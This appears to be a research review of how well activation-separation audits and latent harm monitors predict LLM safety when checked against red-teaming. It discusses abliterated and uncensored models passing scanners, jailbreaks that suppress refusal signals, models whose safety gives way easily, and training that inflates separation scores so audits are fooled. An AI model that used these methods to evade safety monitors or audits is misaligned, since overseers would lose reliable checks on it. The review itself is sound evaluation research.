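The new batch and the reference contain different prompts in this setting, so the effects of the prompts don't cancel out. If a school term starts and thousands of students ask for help with essays, the distribution changes even though nobody is attacking. Either the reference has to cover this ordinary variation, or the auditor has to read the prompts in the crowded region before raising an alarm.

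### Harmless updates and faulty references

Tests for change also flag updates that were meant to be harmless. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and mathematics. At low values of ε, the test flagged all five models every time.

Those alarms weren't necessarily false, since the training had raised toxicity. The most toxic model was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was further from the original than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) has a similar problem with its test set of eight adversarial and five benign fine-tuned models, because benign training can have side effects that look mildly harmful. An auditor has to decide whether "harmless" describes the training data or the resulting model.

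A shift in activations doesn't show whether a model became safer. In *DataShield* (2026), harmless fine-tuning raised the scores of harmful prompts along two directions, one for how harmful the request seems and one for willingness to comply. Harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separate. An auditor who looked only at the harmfulness direction might have concluded that the fine-tuning made the model safer, when it had made the model more compliant.

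The comparison cannot detect faults that the reference shares. If the approved model already helps with phishing emails and the new one does so equally, the difference is zero. Similarly, a new batch of traffic containing 2% jailbreaks looks normal if the recorded traffic has the same share. Parekh lists the need for a trusted base model as CANARY's main limitation. Any scanner that compares a model with a stored baseline, as Messenger's can, has the same limitation.

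### Setting a tolerance for permitted change

Since some change is nearly always present, the auditor needs a null hypothesis that allows for it:

distance between the two models ≤ ε

Richter and colleagues measure the distance as the largest gap that any permitted network φ can produce between the two models' average scores. MMD has the same form, with functions from a kernel's space in place of networks. They chose ε by measuring changes whose importance is easier to judge:

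- Changing the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks words, moved Llama's toxicity scores by 0.0038. This suits an auditor who will accept almost no change.
- Adding worked examples to the prompt moved its translation scores by 0.0072. A developer might accept any update that matters no more than rewording the prompt.
- Tuning the model to refuse less moved its toxicity scores by 0.076. As a tolerance this is far too generous for a safety audit, because a model that had changed just as much would pass.

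Sampling settings don't change a model's activations on a given prompt, so an activation audit needs a different baseline. The auditor could fine-tune several copies of the approved model on acceptable data and measure how far each copy's activations move from the original's. Parekh flags any model that scores more than two standard deviations above the average for clean models, and puts the false-positive rate below 2.5%. That holds if the scores are normally distributed and the auditor knows their mean and standard deviation. If the auditor has to estimate both from only five clean models, the rate is about 7%.

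The auditor should also test whether those copies still refuse harmful requests. More than half of the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data became noticeably more compliant, and a tolerance based on such models would allow the change that the audit is meant to catch. A better tolerance is larger than the distance moved by copies that kept their refusals and smaller than the distance moved by copies that lost them. If the two ranges overlap, distance is the wrong measure, because no ε can separate the two groups.

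The direction of a shift can matter more than its size. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) replaces the hypothesis that two samples are equal with one that the new sample is not substantively worse. It gives each observation an outlier score and checks whether the new sample has more outliers. An auditor of activations could likewise allow any movement that keeps harmful prompts on the refusing side of the approved model's cut-off, and limit only movement to the other side. The auditor would first have to show, by intervening on the model or testing its replies, that activations on the refusing side do lead to refusals.

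Tolerances also add up. If an auditor compares each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each move the model by just under ε can take it almost 10ε from the version that passed the original safety tests. The auditor should therefore keep that version and compare every later one with it.

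## Do the results agree with red-teaming?

Activation measurements agree with red-teaming fairly well when an auditor compares versions of one model with a trusted original. They are much less reliable for ranking models from different developers. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of MMD, energy or classifier tests with red-teaming across many models, so this evidence comes from related measures of separation.

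P-values from those tests would not help much in such a comparison anyway, because PERMANOVA was significant for all 16 models in Lee and colleagues' ranking. Researchers have instead asked whether models with larger separations comply less often.

### Fourteen models and 20 requests

From the scores of 16 prompt pairs along its fitted direction, Messenger's scanner computes

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

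where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmful prompts' scores, and μ₋ and σ₋ are those of the harmless ones. If harmful prompts average 8 with a standard deviation of 3, and harmless ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the separation is 6/√5, or 2.7. The scanner would issue a warning, because 2.7 lies between its cut-offs of 2 and 3.5.

To measure behaviour, Messenger sent each of 14 models 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, in nine categories such as fraud and malware. A program searched the first 250 characters of each reply for refusal phrases and classed it as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The published rates are consistent with counting partial compliance as half.

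| Model | Type | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Official chat | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Official chat | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| DarkIdol (Llama-3.1-8B) | Uncensored | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Official chat | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Official chat | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
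| Gemma-2-9B-it | Official chat | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Official chat | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, abliterated | Refusals removed | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | Refusals removed | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Official chat | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Dolphin-2.9.4 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Uncensored | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
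| Dolphin-2.9 (Llama-3-8B) | Uncensored | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Base | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |

Models with larger separations tended to comply less. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was −0.546 (p = 0.043). With only 14 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.02, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks, was −0.423 (p = 0.13).

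The scanner also measures separation between prompt injections and ordinary instructions, and between tasks a model should refuse and similar acceptable ones. It bases its verdict on the lowest of the three separations, which correlated less strongly with compliance (Pearson −0.505, p = 0.065; Spearman −0.273, p = 0.34). Only one of the four correlations was significant at the 5% level.

The negative correlation comes from the difference between two groups of models. Six official chat models complied with at most 57% of requests, and the other eight models complied with at least 75%. Within the first group, the correlation between separation and compliance is only 0.04. Within the second, it is about +0.66, the opposite of the expected direction. The separation score helps identify models that have lost most of their refusals, but in this sample it did not help distinguish which of two ordinary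 chat models is safer.

Correcting for the uncertainty in both the separations and the compliance rates would strengthen the correlation only to about −0.6, so measurement noise isn't the main reason it is weak.

### How well the cut-offs work

At a cut-off of 3.5, the scanner flags six of the eight highly compliant models and none of the other six, so it classifies 12 of the 14 correctly. However, Messenger chose the cut-off using these same models.

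Leave-one-out cross-validation gives a fairer estimate. It sets the cut-offs using 13 models, classifies the fourteenth, and repeats this for every model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 88%). Always guessing "pass" would have classified seven correctly. The cut-off for passing ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, depending on which model was left out.

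These verdicts were compared with labels based on each model's type, so some of the errors are debatable. The scanner failed Mistral, which counted as an error because Mistral is an official chat model, even though it complied with 95% of requests. Rating the abliterated Llama model "critical" instead of "warning" also counted as an error, even though that model complied with 93%. The other two errors were more serious because the scanner passed DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma model.

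The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. Messenger's bootstrap intervals for each model and contrast had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass mark. If the scanner used the lower end of each interval, as Messenger recommends, four more official chat models would fall below 3.5. The intervals themselves look unreliable at the extremes, since the highest estimate in the table lies above its interval and the two lowest lie below theirs.

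A single cut-off also assumes that separation means the same thing in every model family. Messenger's appendix gives reason to doubt this:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 5.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.75 | 4.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.29 | 4.66 |

The Gemma base model has had no safety fine-tuning, but it passes with a higher score than the chat version. The base model was not one of the 14 models in the behavioural comparison.

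### The two modified models that passed

DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma model both passed the separation check and complied almost every time. Scanning other layers didn't help, because DarkIdol's separation stayed above 4 at every layer between 20% and 90% of the way through the model, and the abliterated Gemma's scores were nearly the same as the original's throughout.

The scanner's second check compares a model with a stored baseline from the official version. It measures the cosine similarity between the two models' harm directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A model fails if the similarity is below 0.8 or its separation has changed by more than 20%. The abliterated Llama model fails on both counts, with a similarity of 0.55 and a 41% fall in separation.

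Whether this check also catches the abliterated Gemma model depends on the layer. Messenger reports that it does, with similarity falling to 0.70 at some layers, but the average across layers is about 0.84. At the layer Messenger describes as Gemma's best, the similarity is 0.83 and the separation has fallen by about 15%, so the model would pass both limits there. DarkIdol also passes the baseline check, because its fine-tuning left both the separation and the direction largely intact.

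### Following a jailbreak through a conversation

Lin and colleagues' method, N-GLARE, tracks activations through four kinds of conversation: ordinary ones, jailbreaks that build up over several turns, the same jailbreaks with the model's replies replaced by a standard refusal, and conversations that repeat the harmful request plainly. The calculation has five steps:

1. Just before each reply, record the last token's activation and average it within the lower, middle and upper layers.
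2. Use the ordinary conversations to find the main directions in which activations normally vary.
3. At each turn, take the part of the activation that those directions can't account for, and measure the angle between it and the next step in the conversation's path. An angle below 90 degrees means that the conversation is moving further from normal.
4. Divide the path into slices and, within each slice, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the angles from two kinds of conversation.
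5. Add up the slices and average over the three groups of layers.

The result is the Jensen–Shannon separability, or JSS. To rank models, Lin and colleagues combine two ratios with equal weight. The first is the JSS between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations, divided by the JSS between plain harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The second is the lowest JSS between jailbreaks and ideal refusals in any slice, divided by the highest. A model scores well on the second ratio if jailbreaks remain distinct from ideal refusals through the whole conversation.

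This study's behavioural testing is much larger than Messenger's, with 21 red-teaming protocols and over 7,000 test cases. Lin and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. They report near-perfect agreement within small groups of models, and somewhat lower but still highly significant agreement as they add more models.

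One reason to doubt this result is that Lin and colleagues devised and tested the combined score in the same experiment, and they report no test on models set aside beforehand. JSS can be turned into a single score in many ways. If someone tried 20 scores unrelated to safety on 35 models, the best would typically have a rank correlation of about 0.3 by chance.

They also don't explain how they chose the small groups. Two unrelated rankings of 35 models will usually agree perfectly on some group of eight or nine, so choosing groups where the rankings agree would almost guarantee an impressive result.

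The appendix also doesn't seem to support the main finding. It lists both ratios and an overall safety score for 36 models. Combined as described, the ratios have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.12 with the safety score across 35 of the models (95% interval roughly −0.2 to 0.4). Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lowest combined score but one of the highest safety scores. The table and the figures may come from different runs or use different scaling, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that N-GLARE reproduces red-team rankings is weakly supported.

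### Stability and early warning

Lin and colleagues also tested whether N-GLARE ranks models similarly when the data changes. Across four sets of jailbreak conversations, its rankings of 10 models had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.72 and a mean Kendall's τ of 0.54. A τ of 0.54 means that two rankings agreed on about 77% of model pairs. The figures were similar, 0.70 and 0.52, when the source of ordinary conversations changed. The rankings are therefore moderately repeatable, but this doesn't show that they predict behaviour.

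Their training experiments give better evidence of a link with behaviour. They fine-tuned some copies of one model to prefer safe answers and others to prefer harmful ones, and tracked separability and replies during training. When training favoured safe answers, the separability between jailbreaks and ideal refusals changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, with a median lead of 4.4 steps. When training favoured harmful answers, about 76% of runs showed a similar lag.

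But separability changed before the unsafe rate (the share of replies that a separate safety model judged harmful) in 45% of runs and after it in 48%. So separability may give early warning that a model is starting to refuse less, but these runs don't show that it does the same for harmful replies.

In another experiment, a small classifier used activations to distinguish the early, middle and late stages of a jailbreak. It scored 0.85 to 0.97 on aligned Llama models and about 0.33 on versions with their alignment removed. These two sets of scores may not be comparable, because 0.33 is equal to guessing among three stages but worse than guessing between two.

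The claimed saving of more than 99% also depends on how Lin and colleagues measure computation. They count a forward pass over a whole prompt as one token, although a pass over 500 tokens takes far more arithmetic than generating one. They use jailbreak conversations that already exist, while the red-teaming pipeline has to run a model to write its attacks. They also leave out the time to compute the statistics, which they consider negligible. N-GLARE still needs much less computation, since it avoids generating and judging replies, but the token count exaggerates the difference.

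### Comparing versions of one model

Haldar and colleagues measure separation by the Bhattacharyya distance between safe and harmful prompts, which they call a "statistically significant indicator for model safety". According to Papernotes' summary, this distance had a correlation of −0.82 (p < 0.001) with attack success on SALAD, a safety benchmark, and 0.70 with an overall robustness score.

The experiments used five models. Five points with a correlation of −0.82 would give a p-value of only about 0.09, so the calculation must include several trained versions of each model. Those versions share a starting point and aren't independent evidence about models in general. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show the pattern:

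| Training method | Distance | Attack success, SALAD | Attack success, AdvBench | Overall robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 59.1% | 4.6% | 5.6 |
| KTO | 4.25 | 56.9% | 1.0% | 41.8 |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 49.8% | 0.2% | 92.0 |
| BCO | 11.77 | 45.4% | 0.6% | 76.0 |

Haldar and colleagues developed the training method KLDO from their theory. On SALAD, attack success falls steadily as the distance grows, but the other measures follow the distance less closely. KTO barely increases the distance over DPO but is far more robust overall, and KLDO is more robust than BCO despite a smaller distance. *f-GRPO and Beyond* nevertheless uses the distance itself as a measure of robustness. This is risky because the distance doesn't consistently match robustness even among four versions of one small model.

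The study that comes nearest to testing a two-sample statistic against behaviour is Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*. Their index averages two measures of how well safe and unsafe activations form separate clusters. One of these, the Calinski–Harabasz index, is the pseudo-F from PERMANOVA under another name. The other, the inverse of the Xie–Beni index, gives the same ranking when the two groups are of equal and fixed size. For N activations divided equally between the groups,

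Calinski–Harabasz index = (N − 2)/4 × (1 / Xie–Beni index)

In the earlier example with activations at 0, 1, 3 and 4, the inverse Xie–Beni index is 36 and the Calinski–Harabasz index is 18, the same as the pseudo-F. So with equal groups, the combined index is just the pseudo-F multiplied by a constant.

Borah and colleagues report that their index correlates with judges' scores. Their validation compares four conditions based on Llama-2-7B, two of which use the same model with different prompts. With only four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Most of their safe prompts are general-knowledge questions, such as one about the official language of Suriname, so they differ from the harmful requests in many ways besides safety.

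### The closest agreement so far

The best agreement with red-teaming comes from a method that uses a trusted reference. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 harmless and 11 harmful prompts to fit a refusal direction at several layers of each model family's official chat model. It then measures how closely another version's activations on harmful and jailbreak prompts align with that direction. The official Llama-3.1-8B model averages 0.238 and an abliterated version averages −0.168, a drop of 0.406.

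To turn the drop into a score from 0 to 100, they use other versions whose compliance they have already measured:

RAS = 100 / (1 + exp(5(D − 0.75)))

Here D is the drop, adjusted for model family and rescaled so that a typical highly compliant version has a D of about 1. A model with no drop scores 97.7, and one with D = 1 scores 22.

Huang and colleagues tested RAS on 18 model versions they hadn't used for calibration, six each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. RAS correlated with the share of harmful requests that each model did not carry out (Pearson 0.934, Spearman 0.851). It put 127 of the 153 pairs of models in the same order as the behavioural test did.

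RAS has a much stronger correlation than Messenger's separation measure, even among versions of the same model. Across the five Messenger models that are Llama-3.1-8B or were built from it, the correlation between separation and compliance is only −0.06. Across six Llama versions, RAS had a correlation of 0.926. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differ, but one plausible reason for the gap is that Messenger measures separation along a new direction in each model, while RAS keeps the trusted model's direction and can detect harmful prompts moving away from it.

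The figures probably overstate how well RAS would rank models in ordinary use. The 18 versions include uncensored and abliterated ones, and telling these from well-behaved models is easier than ranking models that mostly refuse. The versions also come from only three families. Within the Gemma family, the interval for the Spearman correlation runs from 0 to 1.

Alignment predicted compliance poorly for some models. Lexi-Uncensored-V2 and Nemotron-Nano, both Llama variants, had nearly the same alignment on harmful prompts (0.064 and 0.074), but Lexi-Uncensored-V2 complied with 94% of requests and Nemotron-Nano with 28%. One Gemma variant had lower alignment than the official model but complied with fewer requests (8% against 23%).

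RAS can't be used to compare the safety of different families' official models, because every reference starts at 97.7 by design. For example, the official Llama and Gemma models get the same score, although Llama complied with 11% of requests and Gemma with 23%.

The time saved also depends on already having behavioural results. Scanning five Llama versions took 907 seconds, including setup, while testing their replies took 2,862. But setup requires compliance rates for the reference and seven calibration models. If an auditor had to collect those rates at the same speed as the reply tests, RAS would save time overall only when auditing eleven or more Llama versions.

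### How reliable are the red-team scores?

The behavioural test could also cause weak agreement. The official Llama-3.1-8B complied with 57% of Messenger's requests but only 11% of Huang and colleagues'. The two studies used different requests and judged replies differently, so an activation score that matched one compliance rate could not match the other.

Twenty requests are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval is about 36% to 76% for an observed compliance rate of 57%, and about 1% to 24% for an observed rate of 5%. To tell compliance rates of 5% and 10% apart with 80% power, an auditor would need about 435 independent requests per model.

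Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They applied eight automated judges to the same replies from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For one attack, which adds a string of odd characters to the request, an author labelled all 1,040 replies by hand.

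The author judged 48 of those replies harmful. A search for refusal phrases, similar to Messenger's method, found 41 of the 48 but also counted 27 others. The search can't distinguish useful instructions for a crime from a joke or a confused answer. This could matter for Messenger's base models, which often continue a question instead of answering it. A reply that only adds more questions contains no refusal phrase, so it would count as compliance.

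Two of the more sophisticated judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. Most of the moderation tool's extra detections in Llama-3 were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels aren't a perfect standard either, since they come from one person.

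When Wan and colleagues removed the models' refusal direction (abliteration), all eight judges found a higher rate of harmful replies than under the other attack, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Automated judges can therefore show that an abliterated model is less safe than the original, but they can reverse the safety ranking of two models that both usually refuse.

The choice of attack can also reverse which model ranks as safer. Lin and colleagues give Llama-2-13B-chat and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct similar overall safety scores of 75 and 79. Against the Adaptive attack, Llama scores 85 and Qwen 11. Against DRA, which disguises a harmful request and asks the model to reconstruct it, Llama scores 12 and Qwen 83. No single activation score can match both rankings, so a reported correlation with "safety" depends on which attacks went into the average.

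A model can give different replies to the same prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that an attack success rate records only the replies a model gave, and misses harmful ones that it might give on another try. If a model answers a request harmfully 5% of the time, one randomly sampled reply will miss this 95% of the time, while 100 samples will almost certainly reveal it. Messenger generated a single reply per request by always choosing the most likely next token, as did Huang and colleagues, so a request that a model usually refuses could count as entirely safe.

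## Can a model pass the test and still be unsafe?

Yes. DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma model both passed Messenger's scanner, but the separation in their activations no longer led to refusals.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for recognition and refusal at different tokens. They recorded activations at the request's last token and at the template's last token, just before the reply. At each position they located a cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and a cluster of harmless requests that it answered. Harm and refusal coincide in these clusters, so the clusters can't show which of the two the activations track. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

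At the request's last token, the requests that the model handled wrongly fell nearer the cluster that matched their harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered looked like other harmful requests. At the template's last token, they fell nearer the cluster that matched the model's behaviour, so the same request looked like the harmless ones that the model answered. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides.

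Zhao and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activations. Either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish them. They therefore asked the model whether a request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally didn't. The harmfulness direction must do more than trigger the words of a refusal, since "Certainly" expresses agreement.

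A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just trigger refusal-like words, whatever those mean in context. This casts some doubt on the name "refusal direction", but the harmfulness and refusal directions still have different effects.

The harmfulness representation contributes to refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), restoring the harm direction in two models under attack raised their refusal rates by 34 and 17 percentage points more than a random change of the same size did. But a model can stop refusing and keep the representation. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests had minimal effect on it, and Cao and colleagues' harm probe still fully separated harmful from harmless requests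 at the request's last token after refusals weakened. An auditor who tests only that token could pass a model even after it stopped refusing.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports a similar split in how models judge requests. Some modified models reliably carried out harmful requests but, when asked, said that those requests violated policy and should be refused. Others complied and no longer judged the requests that way. If activations follow these judgements, a test of separation would be more likely to catch the second kind of model.

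Jailbreaks also differ in which internal signals they suppress. *HARC* (2026) compares three and finds that one suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, another suppressed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal rose, and the third suppressed both. The harmfulness signal partly returned once the model was writing its reply, but a test on the prompt's activations would miss this.

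A high harmfulness score doesn't mean an attack will work. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), the score usually ranked successful attacks below failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.220. A set of attack prompts could therefore score clearly higher than harmless prompts on average mainly because of the attacks that failed.

### Do activations catch what refusals miss?

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness representation to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its activations are more similar to the harmful average than to the harmless one. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasively worded harmful prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier. If monitors like this detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, activations contain safety information that red-teaming misses.

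*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests this on 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. It uses 1,712 harmful requests with innocent-looking or persuasive wording and 536 harmless ones that sound alarming or resemble jailbreaks. It compares 38 ways of reading harm from activations, spread over both token positions.

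Any monitor can catch more harmful prompts by raising more false alarms. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, which was 4.5% for the median model. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts that each method caught at that threshold.

| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
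| Latent Guard, request's last token | 23% |
| Latent Guard, template's last token | 44% |
| Linear probe, request's last token | 31% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Neural network on text embeddings | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

On prompts from familiar sources, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard's median AUROC at the request's last token was 0.62. A two-sample test would still reject the null hypothesis, because with this many independent prompts, 0.62 is more than eight standard errors above chance. But the monitor caught fewer harmful prompts than the model itself refused.

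At the template's last token, Latent Guard outperformed the model's refusals. To find out whether it was detecting harm or predicting the model's decision, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models and looked at prompts that one model refused and the other answered. Suppose model A's monitor scores A's refused prompts above B's 60% of the time. If B's monitor ranks the prompts in the same order, it will score B's refused prompts above A's 40% of the time. Adding the two figures and subtracting 1 gives 0, which is the result for any score that depends only on the prompt. The result is positive if each monitor tracks its own model's decisions.

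On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the request's last token and 0.23 at the template's last token, while the model's probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.45. On the reworded prompts, every reading that beat the model's refusals scored at least 0.25, and no reading that scored 0.18 or less clearly beat them. The better monitors were measuring how inclined the model was to refuse, so they can predict a refusal before the model writes it but can't serve as an independent check on the model.

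Part of the gain also came from how the study counted refusals. A program searched each reply for standard refusal phrases. An audit of 135 harmful requests that the program had marked as answered found harmful help in only 13 replies. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words.

These results support Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two token positions, but they weaken one piece of evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues collected some of their "accepted" harmful requests under altered conditions in which models refused less. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models, the models mostly gave incoherent replies in place of the lost refusals, and compliance didn't rise.

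For an audit, separation at the template's last token largely duplicates a refusal test on the same prompts. Separation at the request's last token depends less on the model's behaviour, but a classifier that sees only the text separates the prompts about as well.

### Models that refuse but give way easily

Both kinds of test measure a model as it is. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model can be changed. They modified three small chat models, and the modified versions refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals. A probe trained to distinguish the originals' refusals from compliant replies worked equally well on the modified models. But small interventions made the modified models comply far more readily. Each table cell gives the original model's result, then the modified model's.

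| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Probe's gap between unsafe and safe replies (maximum 1) | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Harmful compliance after a small targeted change to activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Steps of harmful training to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

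Random changes of the same size produced harmful compliance on at most 12% of prompts, so the modified models weren't vulnerable to changes in every direction. An attack using only the prompt also succeeded more often on the modified Llama model (13 of 25 requests) than on the original (4 of 25).

The "audit gap" is Jiang and colleagues' term for the difference between what observation can certify and what intervention reveals. Separation has this gap because it measures how far apart two groups of activations are, not how far they would have to move to change the reply. Two models could both have a separation of 5 standard deviations, while one starts to comply after a shift of 2 and the other after 0.2.

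The experiment doesn't directly show that a two-sample test would pass these models. The probe compared refusals with compliant replies, using activations averaged over the reply, whereas the audits compare harmful with harmless prompts. At the last prompt token, the modified models' activations in the middle layers were close to those of an openly harmful model. An auditor with the original model could probably have detected that shift, but would also have needed the harmful model to interpret it.

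Jiang and colleagues also don't claim that such models are common. They ran the same interventions on five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of them safety-trained, and none of those four showed a large effect. The clearest effect was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a targeted change and 8 of 60 after a random one.

### Traces of earlier training

A model's training history can leave differences that don't show in its refusals. *DANGERLENS* compares two groups of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes. Both groups received the same final safety training, but one had previously trained on harmful examples. After the safety training, the average attack success rate was below 0.5% in both groups at every size.

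The probe translates activations from several points in a model's reply into a list of the 20 vocabulary entries they most strongly suggest. A language model then counts the entries that express harmful goals or methods, without access to the group labels. Models with the harmful history averaged about 0.07 more such entries per list at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 0.11 more at 4 billion, or roughly one extra entry in every 9 to 15 lists. The difference was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and hazard type. The difference depends on the translation method, since a simpler one showed no increase in the smallest model.

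The two histories had larger effects on behaviour when all the models received the same further harmful training. After 200 examples, the attack success rates were:

| Model size | Safety training only | Earlier harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7 billion | 43.3% | 47.3% |

With only three training runs per group, the result at 7 billion parameters is well within the variation between runs. The gap at 4 billion had disappeared by 800 examples. So the harmful history seems to make a model's safety easier to undo at first, at least for the two smaller models.

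The refusal rate, with almost no failures, didn't show this difference, and separation might not show it either. *DANGERLENS* found it by comparing models with each other, so its result doesn't show that comparing harmful with harmless prompts inside one model would reveal that model's history. An auditor who has only the final model may have no way to tell that a slightly raised count is unusual.

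### When developers train for separation

If a large separation helps a model pass, developers have a reason to train for it. Some safety methods already train activations directly. One is RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. It starts from a model M and trains a copy M′ to minimise

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β cos(A_u) + γ KL(M, M′)

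Here v_s is the change in activations on safe text and v_u is the change on unsafe text. The term cos(A_u) is the average similarity between the copy's activations on different unsafe texts, and the KL term measures how far the copy's predictions on safe text have moved from the original's. The constants α, β and γ are weights. Training therefore keeps safe activations roughly in place, pushes unsafe ones away from where they were, and makes them point in a similar direction. This will normally increase the distance between the safe and unsafe groups, although the formula doesn't include that distance.

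In Llama 3 8B, Yousefpour and colleagues found that both the straight-line distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts did increase, especially in later layers. Safety also improved, with the average success rate across eight kinds of attack falling from 34.0% to 3.1% in Llama and from 60.6% to 3.2% in Mistral 7B. The models still answered most harmless prompts that sound harmful. Mistral's rate on XSTest, for example, fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%.

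Separation and safety rose together here, but this doesn't show that separation reliably measures safety. The prompts used to measure separation came from WildJailbreak, which also supplied part of the training data, so separation may increase less on prompts from other sources. NPO, which targets only a model's outputs rather than its activations, can also reduce successful attacks. On Mistral, when attackers had no access to the model's internals, 1.2% of attacks succeeded against NPO and 3.5% against RepBend. When attackers had access, NPO did much worse, at 13.6% compared with RepBend's 2.8%. A RepBend model can also relearn harmful behaviour if trained further on unsafe data, so wide separation doesn't show that its safety will last.

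A two-sample test counts differences in activations whether or not they affect the reply. Training could therefore widen the separation without making the model any more likely to refuse, and the audit would record an improvement. A similar failure appears in work by Luke Bailey and others, cited by Jiang and colleagues, where optimising against activation-based defences produced activations that evaded them.

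Training a model's activations can also make it more robust. Of Jiang and colleagues' five released models, Llama-3-8B-RR was trained with Circuit Breaker, the method that inspired RepBend, and no intervention affected it. An auditor can't tell from separation alone whether training produced this kind of robustness or only a better score. The auditor should therefore ask whether activations were a training target and, if they were, rely on interventions and new behavioural tests rather than separation.

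### Safe models that fail the test

The opposite error is failing a model that refuses reliably. The simplest case is a model that refuses everything, as one of Haldar and colleagues' small Qwen models seemed to. Such a model is useless as an assistant, but its low score doesn't mean it will help with a crime.

Messenger's scanner didn't make this error at its pass mark, but it flagged only six models. If 39% of low-scoring models were safe, a random sample of six would still contain no safe ones about 5% of the time.

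The error becomes more likely if the auditor uses the lower end of each model's interval, as Messenger recommends. Gemma-2-9B-it would then get a warning, although it complied with fewer requests than any other model in the study.

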